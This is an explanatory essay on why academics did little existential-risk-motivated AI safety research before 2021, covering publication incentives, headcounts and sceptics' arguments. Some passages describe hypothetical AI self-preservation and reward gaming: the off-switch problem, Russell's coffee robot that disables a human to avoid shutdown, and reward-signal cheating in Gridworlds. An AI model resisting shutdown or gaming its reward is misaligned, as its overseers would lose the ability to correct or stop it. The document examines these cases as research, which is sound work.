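# Why Academics Did Little Existential-Risk-Motivated AI Safety Research Before 2021

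## What needs explaining, and how to compare explanations

Existential-risk-motivated AI safety research is technical work that people do because they fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Very few university researchers did this work before 2021, even though the fear was old by then, several famous people had voiced it, and machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, had become one of the busiest parts of computer science.

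A common explanation is that academics advance by publishing at conferences that reward measurable progress, and safety research of this kind had little to measure. Other explanations include disbelief in the risk, embarrassment, a lack of money and supervisors, vague problems, and a community that wrote mostly for its own websites. These explanations are compatible, and each probably kept some people out. It is harder to judge how important each one was, and the answer depends a good deal on how we define importance.

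### Terms

Existential-risk-motivated safety research differs from neighbouring research in its motive. For example, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch, at Berkeley, and David Krueger, at Montreal, went through twenty-nine lines of AI research and asked how each might help humanity avoid extinction.

Adjacent safety work is research on robustness (reliable behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs), interpretability (working out how a trained system arrives at its outputs), fairness and similar topics. It may help with existential risks, but people do it for other reasons. An engineer who makes a self-driving car less likely to hit a pedestrian is doing adjacent work. Critch and Krueger thought that solutions to such problems might carry over to much more powerful systems, but warned that techniques that don't carry over could give people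 a false sense of security.

Papers do not always state their motive, so it is hard to tell which research was motivated by existential risk. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) set out four families of problems for machine learning researchers and justified them by the growing size and use of AI systems. In a later forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that much of the paper's academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". Counting only papers that state the motive will therefore miss some of this research, while counting by topic will include a lot of related work done for other reasons.

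Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. A single system that could do the work of an accountant, a chemist and a translator as well as people do would be a reasonable candidate, but a program that can only play Go would not, even if it beats the world champion. People in the field call a person's estimate of when AGI will arrive their "timelines". Critch and Krueger argued that AI could become an existential danger without reaching this level, but most of the debate before 2021 took AGI as its reference point.

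Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes systems trained to reduce reported crime. People want less crime, but it might be easier for a capable system to reduce the number of reports.

A benchmark is a shared dataset or environment with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare methods. The best known is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A program's score is the percentage it labels correctly, so anyone can see whether this year's program beats last year's.

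### From speculation to university centres

Until about 2000 there was no field, only scattered essays and a good deal of fiction. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on thinking machines. He also warned, as quoted in Krueger's *Facing ai extinction* (2023), that we should expect "machines to take control". The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, and so on. He called this an intelligence explosion and added that the outcome would be good for humans only if the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge raised the possibility that such an explosion could lead to human extinction. The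 astronomer Martin Rees, who also worried about humanity's survival, put Vinge at the edge of "the visionary fringe" or past it. Burden et al. think Rees's scepticism was perfectly reasonable, since nobody yet had a formal framework or any observations to support such claims.

The first organisations grew up outside computer science departments. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, its original mission was to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and it only later emphasised preventing an unfriendly one. MIRI's main early agenda was agent foundations, mathematical research on idealised reasoning agents. A typical problem concerns an agent with an off switch. If the agent values shutdown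 too little, it will resist being switched off, and if it values shutdown too much, it will behave so badly that its overseers have to press the button. Nate Soares of MIRI and his co-authors showed that making the agent value shutdown and continued operation exactly equally also fails, because the agent then has reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. This brought the subject into a university, but among philosophers, at some distance from the people who built AI systems. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the argument its standard form. In Burden et al.'s summary, AI progress will at some point jump, producing a single system able to dominate the world. Almost any goal would give that system reasons to gather resources and resist interference, so building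 it will end in catastrophe unless its makers take great care. The book's timing helped, because neural networks, programs loosely modelled on brain cells, had improved sharply at image recognition two years earlier, and readers now had a real technology to connect the argument to.

The subject lacked a well-known computer scientist to vouch for it until about 2013, when Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the textbook from which most AI students learn, began to do so. *Professor Stuart Russell's talk*, a report of a lecture he gave in Cambridge, notes that the last chapter of his 1994 textbook was already titled "What if we succeed?" In the lecture he called success in creating AGI the biggest event in human history. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico. Russell and Peter Norvig, his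 textbook co-author, signed the open letter on research priorities that came out the same month. Soares later called the conference the turning point at which top academics began to focus on AI risk.

Cambridge had opened its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2013. The first such centre led by AI researchers came in August 2016, when Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016), the Future of Life Institute's announcement, put the main grant at $5,555,550. The grant came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had just made AI risk a priority. Explaining its decision in *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI*, the foundation wrote that Russell appeared more focused on these risks than any comparably senior, mainstream academic it knew of. Open Philanthropy had reason to praise someone it was funding, but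 it was also actively looking for such academics.

Companies got involved at about the same time. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and set up an ethics board alongside it, and OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015. In 2016 a group of researchers, several of whom went on to do safety work at OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which restated the concern as ordinary machine learning problems. In 2017 DeepMind released AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of toy environments that tested whether a program would, for instance, cheat its reward signal or cause needless side effects. The standard algorithms of the day did badly. OpenAI followed with Safety Gym, in which a simulated robot has to navigate around hazards. Safety therefore had a few small benchmarks before 2021, but they came late.

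Even so, in June 2020 Critch and Krueger wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI explicitly and at length. They knew the earlier agendas well and listed five, including MIRI's and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their complaint was about what researchers had written, so we can't tell from it how many of those researchers had existential risk in mind.

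### Why the period ends in 2020

Growth after 2020 is much harder to credit to any one cause, because doubt about general-purpose AI, lack of money and the shortage of workable problems may all have eased within about eighteen months. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and could summarise text, answer questions and do some arithmetic without separate training for each task, which made general-purpose AI easier to picture. In 2021 former OpenAI staff started the company Anthropic and the non-profit Alignment Research Center, while Redwood Research, another safety organisation, scaled up. In September of that year Hendrycks and colleagues offered academics a list of problems they called ready for research.

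Krueger, who was a doctoral student for part of this period, emphasizes the role of technology. In *Diary of a Doomer*, his memoir of arguing about AI risk, he writes that he had hoped for a cultural change in the AI research community, but that language models brought the change instead.

The 2021 cutoff is partly a convenience. *Timeline of AI safety* places the larger break in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Numbers from after 2021 also need care, because a successful safety topic can become ordinary engineering. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer, began as alignment research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, counts 25 preprints on the method in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to the method having stopped being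 a safety topic and become standard practice. Few of the 2025 preprints can have been motivated by the risk of extinction.

### The publication-incentive account and its rivals

Publication incentives are the pressure to choose problems whose results reviewers will accept, because careers depend on publications. In machine learning, the papers that count appear at a handful of conferences, where reviewers most easily credit a method that beats earlier methods on a benchmark. Before 2021, there were almost no benchmarks for work on extinction risk. A doctoral student who wanted to work on it could spend years on an argument or a theorem that reviewers had no settled way of judging, or could work on image recognition and get a job. On this account, a fair number of researchers may have been worried about extinction risk but worked on other problems because that work was rewarded. If so, good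 benchmarks would have drawn researchers in even if nobody changed their mind about AGI.

Five other explanations compete with this one. Many researchers thought AGI was many decades away, or found the arguments for catastrophe weak, so they saw no reason to spend a career on safety. Talk of AGI carried a stigma, and even researchers who were worried kept quiet to protect their reputations. Grants for this work were scarce, and so were professors who could supervise it. Nobody had stated the problems precisely enough for researchers to agree on what would count as progress. The people who cared most wrote for one another on blogs and forums, where academics rarely saw the work and hiring committees gave no credit for it.

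Critch and Krueger gave four reasons for the lack of technical writing, which are useful because they predate the boom. First, existential safety involves so many people, present and future, that no single researcher can easily pursue it. Second, computer scientists had no custom of writing about the harm their inventions might do. Third, most work relevant to extinction is also relevant to smaller harms, and researchers tend to justify it by the smaller harms because those are more concrete. Fourth, the idea first became popular as science fiction, which deterred some academics. The list includes stigma, and its first reason resembles the explanation that the problem was badly posed, but benchmarks and money are not on it. Their absence counts only slightly against the publication-incentive account, since the list takes up half a page of a preface and doesn't rank its items. The third reason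 also suggests that some of the shortage arose because researchers were not candid about their work's relevance to extinction.

### The hurdle model

All six accounts can be true together, so it helps to picture entry into the field as a series of hurdles. In this hurdle model, a researcher takes up the work only after clearing every hurdle, so the chance of entry is the product of the chances of clearing each one.

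| Hurdle | What the researcher needs | Accounts that would narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | To have heard of the problem | Separate forums |
| Belief | To think that it matters | Doubt about timelines and arguments |
| Openness | To be willing to work on it in view of colleagues | Stigma |
| Support | A workable problem, money and an advisor | Badly posed problems; lack of money and advisors |
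| Publication | To expect reviewers to accept the results | Publication incentives; separate forums |

Krueger met most of these himself. He recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that before he started university in 2007, he did not know that anyone did research on AI. Until the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012, he did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. Later, as he told the newsletter Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most academics wrote off alignment and the community around it as "very fringe". His case shows that the hurdles were real, but not how hard they were to overcome, because he is one person and he overcame all of them. The most informative cases would be people who gave up at some point and never wrote about it.

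All the numbers in the rest of this section are illustrative, chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, and none is an estimate.

Suppose that half of all researchers clear each hurdle, and that clearing one doesn't change the chance of clearing another. Of 32 researchers, 16 have heard of the problem, 8 of those think it matters, 4 of those would work on it openly, 2 of those have a research problem and support, and 1 of those expects to publish. So 1 in 32 enters the field. Without the publication hurdle, 2 would enter. Removing any single hurdle doubles the number who enter, and removing any two quadruples it.

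The percentage of the shortage attributed to each hurdle depends on whether one removes that hurdle from a world with all five or adds it to a world with none. With all five in place, 31 people are missing. Removing only the publication hurdle brings back one of them, about 3% of the shortage. The same holds for each of the other hurdles, so the five percentages add up to about 16%, which leaves most of the shortage without a cause. With no hurdles, all 32 people enter. Adding only the publication hurdle keeps out 16 of them, about 52% of the shortage, and five times 52% is about 258%. Both calculations are correct. They disagree because most of the missing people fail several hurdles, so removing one would not let them in, although any one of those they fail would be enough to keep them out.

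One way to make the shares add up to 100% is to assign each missing person to the first hurdle they fail, but then awareness accounts for 52% and publication for 3% purely because of the order of the hurdles. Another is to count halvings instead of people, which gives each hurdle a fifth. This is a fair summary when the hurdles are independent, but the fifth is a share of the halvings, not of the missing researchers. For the benchmark debate, a better question is how many times larger the field would have been if publishing had been easy and everything else had stayed the same.

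That factor depends on how few researchers clear the hurdle. Suppose that only 1 researcher in 20 clears the belief hurdle and half clear each of the other four. Then 1 in 320 enters the field. If publication became easy for everyone, the figure would rise to 1 in 160. If everyone became convinced that the problem matters, it would rise to 1 in 16, a twentyfold increase. Raising the share of believers from 1 in 20 to just 1 in 10 would have the same effect as removing the publication hurdle. The hurdle that the fewest researchers clear therefore matters most, and someone can agree that publication incentives were bad and still think that they explain little.

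Real hurdles are unlikely to be independent. A person who thinks extinction is a live possibility is probably more willing to put up with colleagues' disapproval. If half of researchers believe in the risk and half are willing to be open about it, independence implies that a quarter clear both hurdles. If 80% of the believers are also willing to be open, the figure is 40%. At the extreme, the same sixteen people out of 32 clear every hurdle. Removing one hurdle then adds nobody to the sixteen who enter, because the other sixteen still fail the remaining four. Correlation can also run the other way. If the most convinced people leave universities for MIRI or a company, fewer believers will remain than a general survey of opinion implies. One therefore cannot take the share of researchers who believe in the risk from one survey and the share who fear for their reputation from another and multiply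 them. One needs the pass rate at each hurdle among the people who have cleared the others.

One hurdle can also cause another. Krueger writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that at one stage students wanted to do alignment but their professors told them it was a waste of time, and that he had this conversation half a dozen times at every AI conference he attended. These students lacked support because their professors did not believe in the work. The publication hurdle may also reduce support over a longer period, because people who cannot publish do not become professors, which leaves the next cohort of students with nobody to supervise them. Suppose removing the publication hurdle also raised the pass rate for support from a half to three quarters. In the original example, three researchers out of 32 would then enter instead of two, and part of what looked like a shortage of advisors would be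 an effect of publication incentives.

The same reasoning can count against the benchmark explanation. Reviewers might have rejected this work because they thought the subject was silly, in which case the publication hurdle was real but a new benchmark would not have removed it. The publication-incentive account therefore requires both that the expectation of rejection kept out many otherwise willing people and that a lack of benchmarks caused that expectation. A good benchmark also attracts people who never cleared the belief hurdle and do not need to, because they want the paper. They add to adjacent safety work, perhaps usefully, but under the definitions given earlier they do not add to the group whose small size needs explaining.

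## How much academic work there was

Nobody systematically counted the academics who feared that AI might wipe out humanity. People in the community concerned about this risk kept lists of one another and their writing. Others later counted papers by topic, usually without knowing why they were written, and their totals reach more than twenty times the community's own.

### Lists of the worried

*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), a post by Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, is the main attempt from the period to estimate how much AI safety work universities were doing. Leech also tallied the work covered in *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, the fourth annual review for donors by the pseudonymous writer Larks, which covered the year's output from organisations working on AI safety. He counted about 110 researchers who had published that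 year and about 50 paper-sized pieces of work.

Leech thought that most of the 110 were in or close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. The 50 pieces exclude MIRI's private work. The review may also have missed some academics, since there is little reason for a guide for donors to cover professors who aren't asking for donations.

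Leech collected several other headcounts, which differ widely. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment, and as far as he knew 37 of them worked on the subject full time. A Google group run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours had 400 members, almost all of them junior. AI Watch, an online database, had 778 names, but many were inactive or worked on existential risks in general. In 2017, 80,000 Hours had estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on making AI safe. The lower figures are more useful here because people can join a mailing list without doing any research.

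All of these figures mix academics with staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI and with people working alone. Leech guessed that "maybe a third" of the work happened at universities. A third of Larks's 110 is about 37 university researchers in the whole world. (It is a coincidence that this matches the number of full-time Alignment Forum posters.)

*TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, December 2020) collected research on the safety of transformative AI, roughly AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. It explicitly required each work, whether technical or strategic, to be motivated by that safety problem and to have substantive content about it. Riedel and Deibel tried to be complete only for conventionally formatted research from 2016 to 2020 by organisations with a significant safety focus, which came to about 360 items. They added about 570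 more, including earlier work and less traditional formats, but didn't claim to have found everything. An academic with no link to a safety organisation could easily be missing, which is a serious gap for anyone trying to count academics.

Motive was also hard to judge. After a commenter pointed out some missing papers by Hendrycks, Riedel added them, but in the discussion under *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* he called them "very borderline". He thought they would exist even if nobody did research for the sake of transformative AI safety, though he allowed that this might be wrong, and he guessed that the next year's review would drop them. Hendrycks and a co-author later wrote that Hendrycks had gone into AI to reduce existential risk, so the database had come close to excluding someone with the motive its editors were looking for.

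Hendrycks objected to this kind of sorting. In a comment published in the Alignment Newsletter in 2021, he asked the alignment community to stop "textbook territorialism" and to welcome very able researchers who don't post on internet forums. A tally of Alignment Forum posters necessarily misses such people. Leech had also met academics, on several occasions, who were interested in aligning AGI but had left no public trace of that interest. The figure of 37 is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount.

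Reviewers inside the community also left out whole areas because they lacked the time to follow them. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* barely covers interpretability, adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) or methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, areas Shah considered relevant but had not kept up with.

### Papers counted by topic

Hendrycks went through the papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the three main general machine learning conferences, by hand and judged about 2% of them to be related to safety. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2021 Venue Overview* lists 2,334 accepted papers, so 2% is about 47 papers. The conference falls a year after the period in question but is close enough to indicate the scale.

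His idea of safety was presumably close to the four areas that Hendrycks and colleagues had set out that September: making systems withstand hazards, detecting hazards, steering systems towards what people want, and reducing hazards in how people deploy them. One paper in his newsletter's *MLSN 3 NeurIPS Safety Paper Roundup*, for example, compares how well two families of image-recognition network handle unusual pictures. Another provides more than 700,000 photographs of over 1,000 species, to test whether a model detects when an image shows something new. A third is a benchmark for learning from preferences, in which simulated teachers skip questions and make random mistakes. Researchers could write any of these papers without thinking about extinction, and many probably did.

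*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) arrived at a much lower share for the same year. Its makers had a language model read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at NeurIPS and the two other main conferences, ICML and ICLR. The model put each paper in one of four classes:

- AI safety, in the sense of risks from frontier systems and misalignment
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
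- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The safety class contained 9 of 2,701 papers in 2019, 26 of 3,669 in 2020 and 31 of 4,674 (0.7%) in 2021. The 2021 share is about a third of Hendrycks's, probably partly because the separate reliability class would absorb papers that Hendrycks called safety. Even this smaller class was not limited to work by people who feared extinction, and its largest subject from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness.

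The closest thing to evidence of motive in the 2026 classification is that five of the nine papers from 2019 had a known safety organisation or funder behind them. Each safety paper also got a score on a seven-point rubric for how centrally it addresses safety, but the score is weak evidence of why its authors wrote it. The people who made the classification point out that conference proceedings leave out workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, which make up a large part of safety work.

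The Emerging Technology Observatory, a research group at Georgetown University, counted a much broader set of papers. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, the observatory put safety at 2% of AI research overall. The share was 5% for American authors (about 8,600 of 172,621 papers between 2017 and 2021) and 1% for China. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), a less reliable report of the same study, lists ethics as well as safety among the topics. If that is right, the total includes a good deal of fairness research.

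Analysts at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), also at Georgetown, were more cautious about what such totals mean. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, they called AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all" and did not try to measure all of it. They searched for clusters of related papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. In reward learning, a system works out what people want instead of following a goal that a programmer wrote down. MIRI's agent foundations work does not clearly fit any of these areas, although it was explicitly motivated by existential risk.

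The counts cover different spans, so it helps to put them on a yearly footing:

| Counter | Work counted | Papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the 2026 classification | Safety papers at three conferences, 2019–2020 | about 18 |
| Hendrycks | Safety-related papers at NeurIPS 2021 | about 47 |
| Larks, in Leech's tally | Work by safety organisations, 2019 | about 50 |
| Riedel and Deibel | Work by safety-focused organisations, 2016–2020 | about 72 |
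| Observatory, as in Semafor | Safety papers by American authors, 2017–2021 | about 1,700 |

Hendrycks and Larks reached similar counts by coincidence. Hendrycks counted a broad range of work at a single conference, while Larks looked at work from a small set of organisations, wherever it was published.

### Leech's model of the overlap

Leech argued that academia is so large that even a small overlap between its ordinary work and the problem of controlling AGI could match everything the dedicated community was doing. On his view, someone who cares about preventing extinction might not mind why a useful paper was written. Such an overlap might exist, since a system that a little noise can reliably break has both a safety problem and a defect that any engineer would want to fix. Transparency, which covers much of what others call interpretability, was also already a large academic fashion,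 and it was a core mechanism in 6 of 11 proposals for aligning AGI that another researcher had recently summarised.

His formula for the safety-relevant share of academic AI work, SR, is

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, meaning making systems able to do more
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems
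- CS is the share of capabilities work that is also useful for short-term safety
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that is also useful for long-term safety, which for Leech means controlling AGI

The first product applies both overlaps to capabilities work. The second applies only one, because it covers research that was about short-term safety from the start. Multiplying SR by the size of the field gives a number of researchers. Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI.

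The following inputs are illustrative, not Leech's own: 90,000 academics, with C at 0.8, S at 0.02, CS at 0.05 and SL at 0.1. The first product is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.004, and the second is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. SR is then 0.006, and 0.6% of 90,000 is 540 people. Leech assumed that a unit of this incidental work was 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed at AGI, which reduces the 540 to the equivalent of 108 dedicated researchers. On these numbers, universities' incidental work would have contributed about as much as the dedicated community, which Larks put at 110 people.

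The result depends mostly on SL, since the formula can be written as SR = SL × (C × CS + S). With the inputs above, the bracket comes to 0.06, or 5,400 academics whose work bears on the safety of present systems. Reading a sample of papers could improve that figure. SL is the fraction of those academics whose work matters for AGI, and nobody can learn it from a sample of papers before AGI exists. Lowering SL from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the 540 people to 54, or about 11 after the discount, while halving CS only cuts the 540 to 360.

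The discount also multiplies everything, so it has the same arithmetic effect as SL. Leech warned that if short-term and long-term safety are separate classes of problem, and work on the first does almost nothing for the second, then a continuous discount is the wrong idea and the relevance is close to zero. He also told readers not to trust the model's average outputs, and later said that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

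The most substantial reply under Leech's post was from a commenter called Buck, who gave roughly a 30% chance that Leech was about right on the relative contributions. Buck thought that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people trying to do something else probably won't help much with some of the core problems. He guessed that the dedicated community did around 70% of the work when weighted by value, and said that this implied a much bigger discount than 80%. With the illustrative inputs of 110 dedicated researchers and 540 academics, the discount would be about 91%. The academics would supply the remaining 30% of the value, which is as much as 47 dedicated researchers would supply, and 47 is about 9% of 540.

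Buck also used Leech's own examples against him. To show that academics produce relevant work, Leech had listed nine contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. He had then remarked that two pieces of work from the dedicated community in 2019 alone seemed more significant than any of the nine, which hardly suggests that the two groups were contributing equally. Leech replied that he had not searched systematically and had just happened across the nine. This is a fair defence of the list, but it means that the list cannot support the model either.

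Another commenter objected to inferring effort from relevance. Academia has a huge field studying animals, and some of its results bear on whether animals are sentient, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare is not neglected. A third was unsure how much less useful research is when its author has never heard of existential risk, and thought the loss could be anywhere from 10% to 98%. With the illustrative inputs, a 10% loss leaves 486 people and a 98% loss leaves 11.

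The 540 people are full-time equivalents. The model would give the same answer if 90,000 academics each spent 0.6% of their time on something helpful. Leech also left the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI and similar university groups out of this side of the calculation to avoid counting them twice. So even if he was entirely right, the model substantially raises the estimate of adjacent safety work without adding to the estimate of university researchers who were working because they feared extinction.

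### The dispute over what AI safety is

Some researchers would say that calling the field small defines it too narrowly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the Safety Conception, under which a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Work on biased hiring software would then be AI safety just as much as work on runaway superintelligence.

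Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against two narrower definitions of AI safety. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, so research on bias, privacy and misinformation is excluded or marginal. On the Engineering Conception, a project counts only if it uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely each one is. This would exclude Bostrom's arguments about why a machine might seek power, as well as proposals to license large models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think a good concept should explain why recognised safety research belongs together and should also help to reduce harm. Under their Safety Conception, a philosopher's work on power-seeking and an engineer's work on detecting anomalies belong to the same field because both aim to prevent harm. The choice of definition also matters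 in practice, since a field's boundaries affect which researchers funders and policymakers listen to. They respond to the worry that the Safety Conception includes almost everything by noting that research on the legitimacy of power, or on how AI might help people flourish, stays outside because it has other aims.

This is a reasonable case about how people should use the term now, but it doesn't change how many academics feared extinction in 2019. Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose setting up a separate discipline for existential risk under any name. One can still count people with a particular motive without giving them a discipline. Their own definition, the Safety Conception, also depends on researchers' aims, though it accepts broader ones. It excludes a doctoral student who improves accuracy on blurred photographs purely to beat the previous score, so topic counts may be too high even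 by the most generous definition.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* reviews peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023 in computer science conferences, interdisciplinary journals and safety engineering outlets. In their Tech Policy Press article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, they report that the number of papers has risen steadily since 2016 and that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction risk. The rest concerned engineering problems and cybersecurity. They use this to argue for a broader mandate for AI safety. The finding also fits the view that academics who wrote openly about extinction were rare, though it somewhat exaggerates their rarity because a search of peer-reviewed papers misses forum posts.

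A shared label alone would not have made safety and ethics researchers one community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and finds that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. Most of those years are after 2020, so the figure is only a rough guide to the earlier period.

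### What was scarce

Research on robustness, interpretability and fairness was a small share of AI research, but it amounted to thousands of papers. Few academics, however, did technical work because they feared extinction or loss of control. The best available guess for 2019 is 37 researchers, based on Larks's review and Leech's "maybe a third". Both numbers are rough, and including academics who kept their motive to themselves would raise the total.

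Out of 90,000 academics, 37 is about 1 in 2,400. Tripling the count, a plausible allowance for hidden sympathisers, only raises this to about 1 in 800. *Unintentional AI safety research*, a LessWrong post, gives a smaller base for comparison, the 15,920 different authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2019, many of whom worked in industry. On that base, 37 is about 1 in 430.

These ratios are far below the 1 in 32 of the first hurdle example, where each of five hurdles stopped half of the researchers who reached it. If five equally hard and independent hurdles produced a ratio between 1 in 430 and 1 in 2,400, each must have stopped roughly 70% to 80% of those who reached it. If some hurdles were easier than that, others must have stopped more.

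## Doubt that the danger was near or real

Of the five hurdles, belief has the most direct evidence, because several groups asked AI researchers what they thought of the risk. A researcher could ignore it for any of three reasons:

- AGI was very far off, or impossible.
- AGI would not be dangerous by default, that is, unless somebody set out to do harm with it.
- The danger was real, but nobody could do useful work on it so early.

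Any one of these doubts was enough to keep a researcher from working on the problem. Someone could accept every step of the argument for catastrophe, think that the work should wait fifty years, and see nothing wrong with continuing to work on image recognition.

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Yampolskiy classified doubts like these and compared them with scepticism about other areas of science. He was not neutral, since he also proposed ways to reduce such doubts among AI researchers. Several doubters had reasons that deserve more serious consideration than the comparison suggests.

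### The case for waiting

In early 2015 Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu and a well-known teacher of machine learning, said that he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars (Jezebel, *The case against killer robots*). People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years and it might then get crowded, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now" (quoted in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum post about the interview). He repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, where he was more concerned about jobs (Higginbotham 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*).

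Ng had a technical reason for thinking AGI was distant. Baidu had trained its translation systems on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, yet they still translated much worse than people who had read a small fraction of those texts. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way. If so, more data and faster computers would not be enough to reach AGI, and somebody would have to discover that way of learning first. In an interview with Stanford News (2019), he said that general intelligence might be hundreds or thousands of years away and that nobody saw a clear path to it.

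The best version of Ng's argument requires only that AGI depends on an idea nobody has had yet, which was reasonable to believe in 2015. It works even if AGI is not hundreds of years away. Someone planning for a crowded Mars in 2015 would not know whether the settlers would live in domes or tunnels, or who would govern them, so most of the plan would be useless. Someone designing safeguards in 2015 for a machine that runs on an undiscovered principle would have the same problem.

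People on the other side often agreed with Ng that human-level AI was far off. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) predicted that it would arrive later than AI scientists tended to expect, but argued for starting safety work anyway because making such systems safe would probably take several decades of research and coordination. So the disagreement was largely about how early safety research had to start. Suppose AGI is sixty years away and the safety research takes thirty. Then the research can wait thirty years without harm, provided that somebody notices when the thirty years are up. If there is also a 10% chance that AGI arrives within a decade, waiting carries a 10% chance that the research will finish at least twenty years late.

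Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would warn people that AGI was getting close. His article, summarised in the forum post *New article from Oren Etzioni*, listed fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that work out for themselves what learning problem to solve. This is a sensible way to deal with an uncertain date, but it works only if the warning leaves enough time for the necessary research. Five years' warning would not be much help if that research took thirty.

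A smaller group thought that AGI would never come. In IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley textbook author, was surprised that AI researchers themselves now called such machines impossible. His favourite precedent for distrusting such claims was from 1933, when Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. The example shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about his own field, but not how often this happens, since people rarely retell the cases in which the sceptic was right.

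### Whether AGI would be dangerous by default

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a different argument in their 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They thought people associate intelligence with domination because both helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But intelligence only provides the means to reach a goal, and the goal must come from somewhere else. Evolution gave animals an instinct for survival and, in some species, an urge to dominate, but AI systems did not evolve that way. According to a summary in the newsletter Turing Post, the article also said that dominance-seeking correlates more with testosterone than with intelligence.

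This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a clever enough machine will start to want power. Russell had a different worry, which he illustrated with a small mathematical example in the online argument that followed. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves that argument, and another post, *Fetch The Coffee!*, quotes the example at length. A robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Say the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is 1%. The robot's expected reward is 0.99 if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore the best policy, even though nobody gave the robot a survival instinct. Instrumental convergence is the name for Bostrom's point that almost any goal would lead a capable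 system to resist interference.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on how little the reward includes. With a penalty of 0.02 for disabling a human, pressing the button yields 0.98, so the robot leaves it alone. LeCun's defenders can argue that any competent engineer would add the penalty, and Russell's can reply that engineers would have to think of every such penalty in advance, while the machine would be better than they are at finding one they forgot. The toy example cannot settle who is right about real systems, and before 2021 no system was capable enough to test it on.

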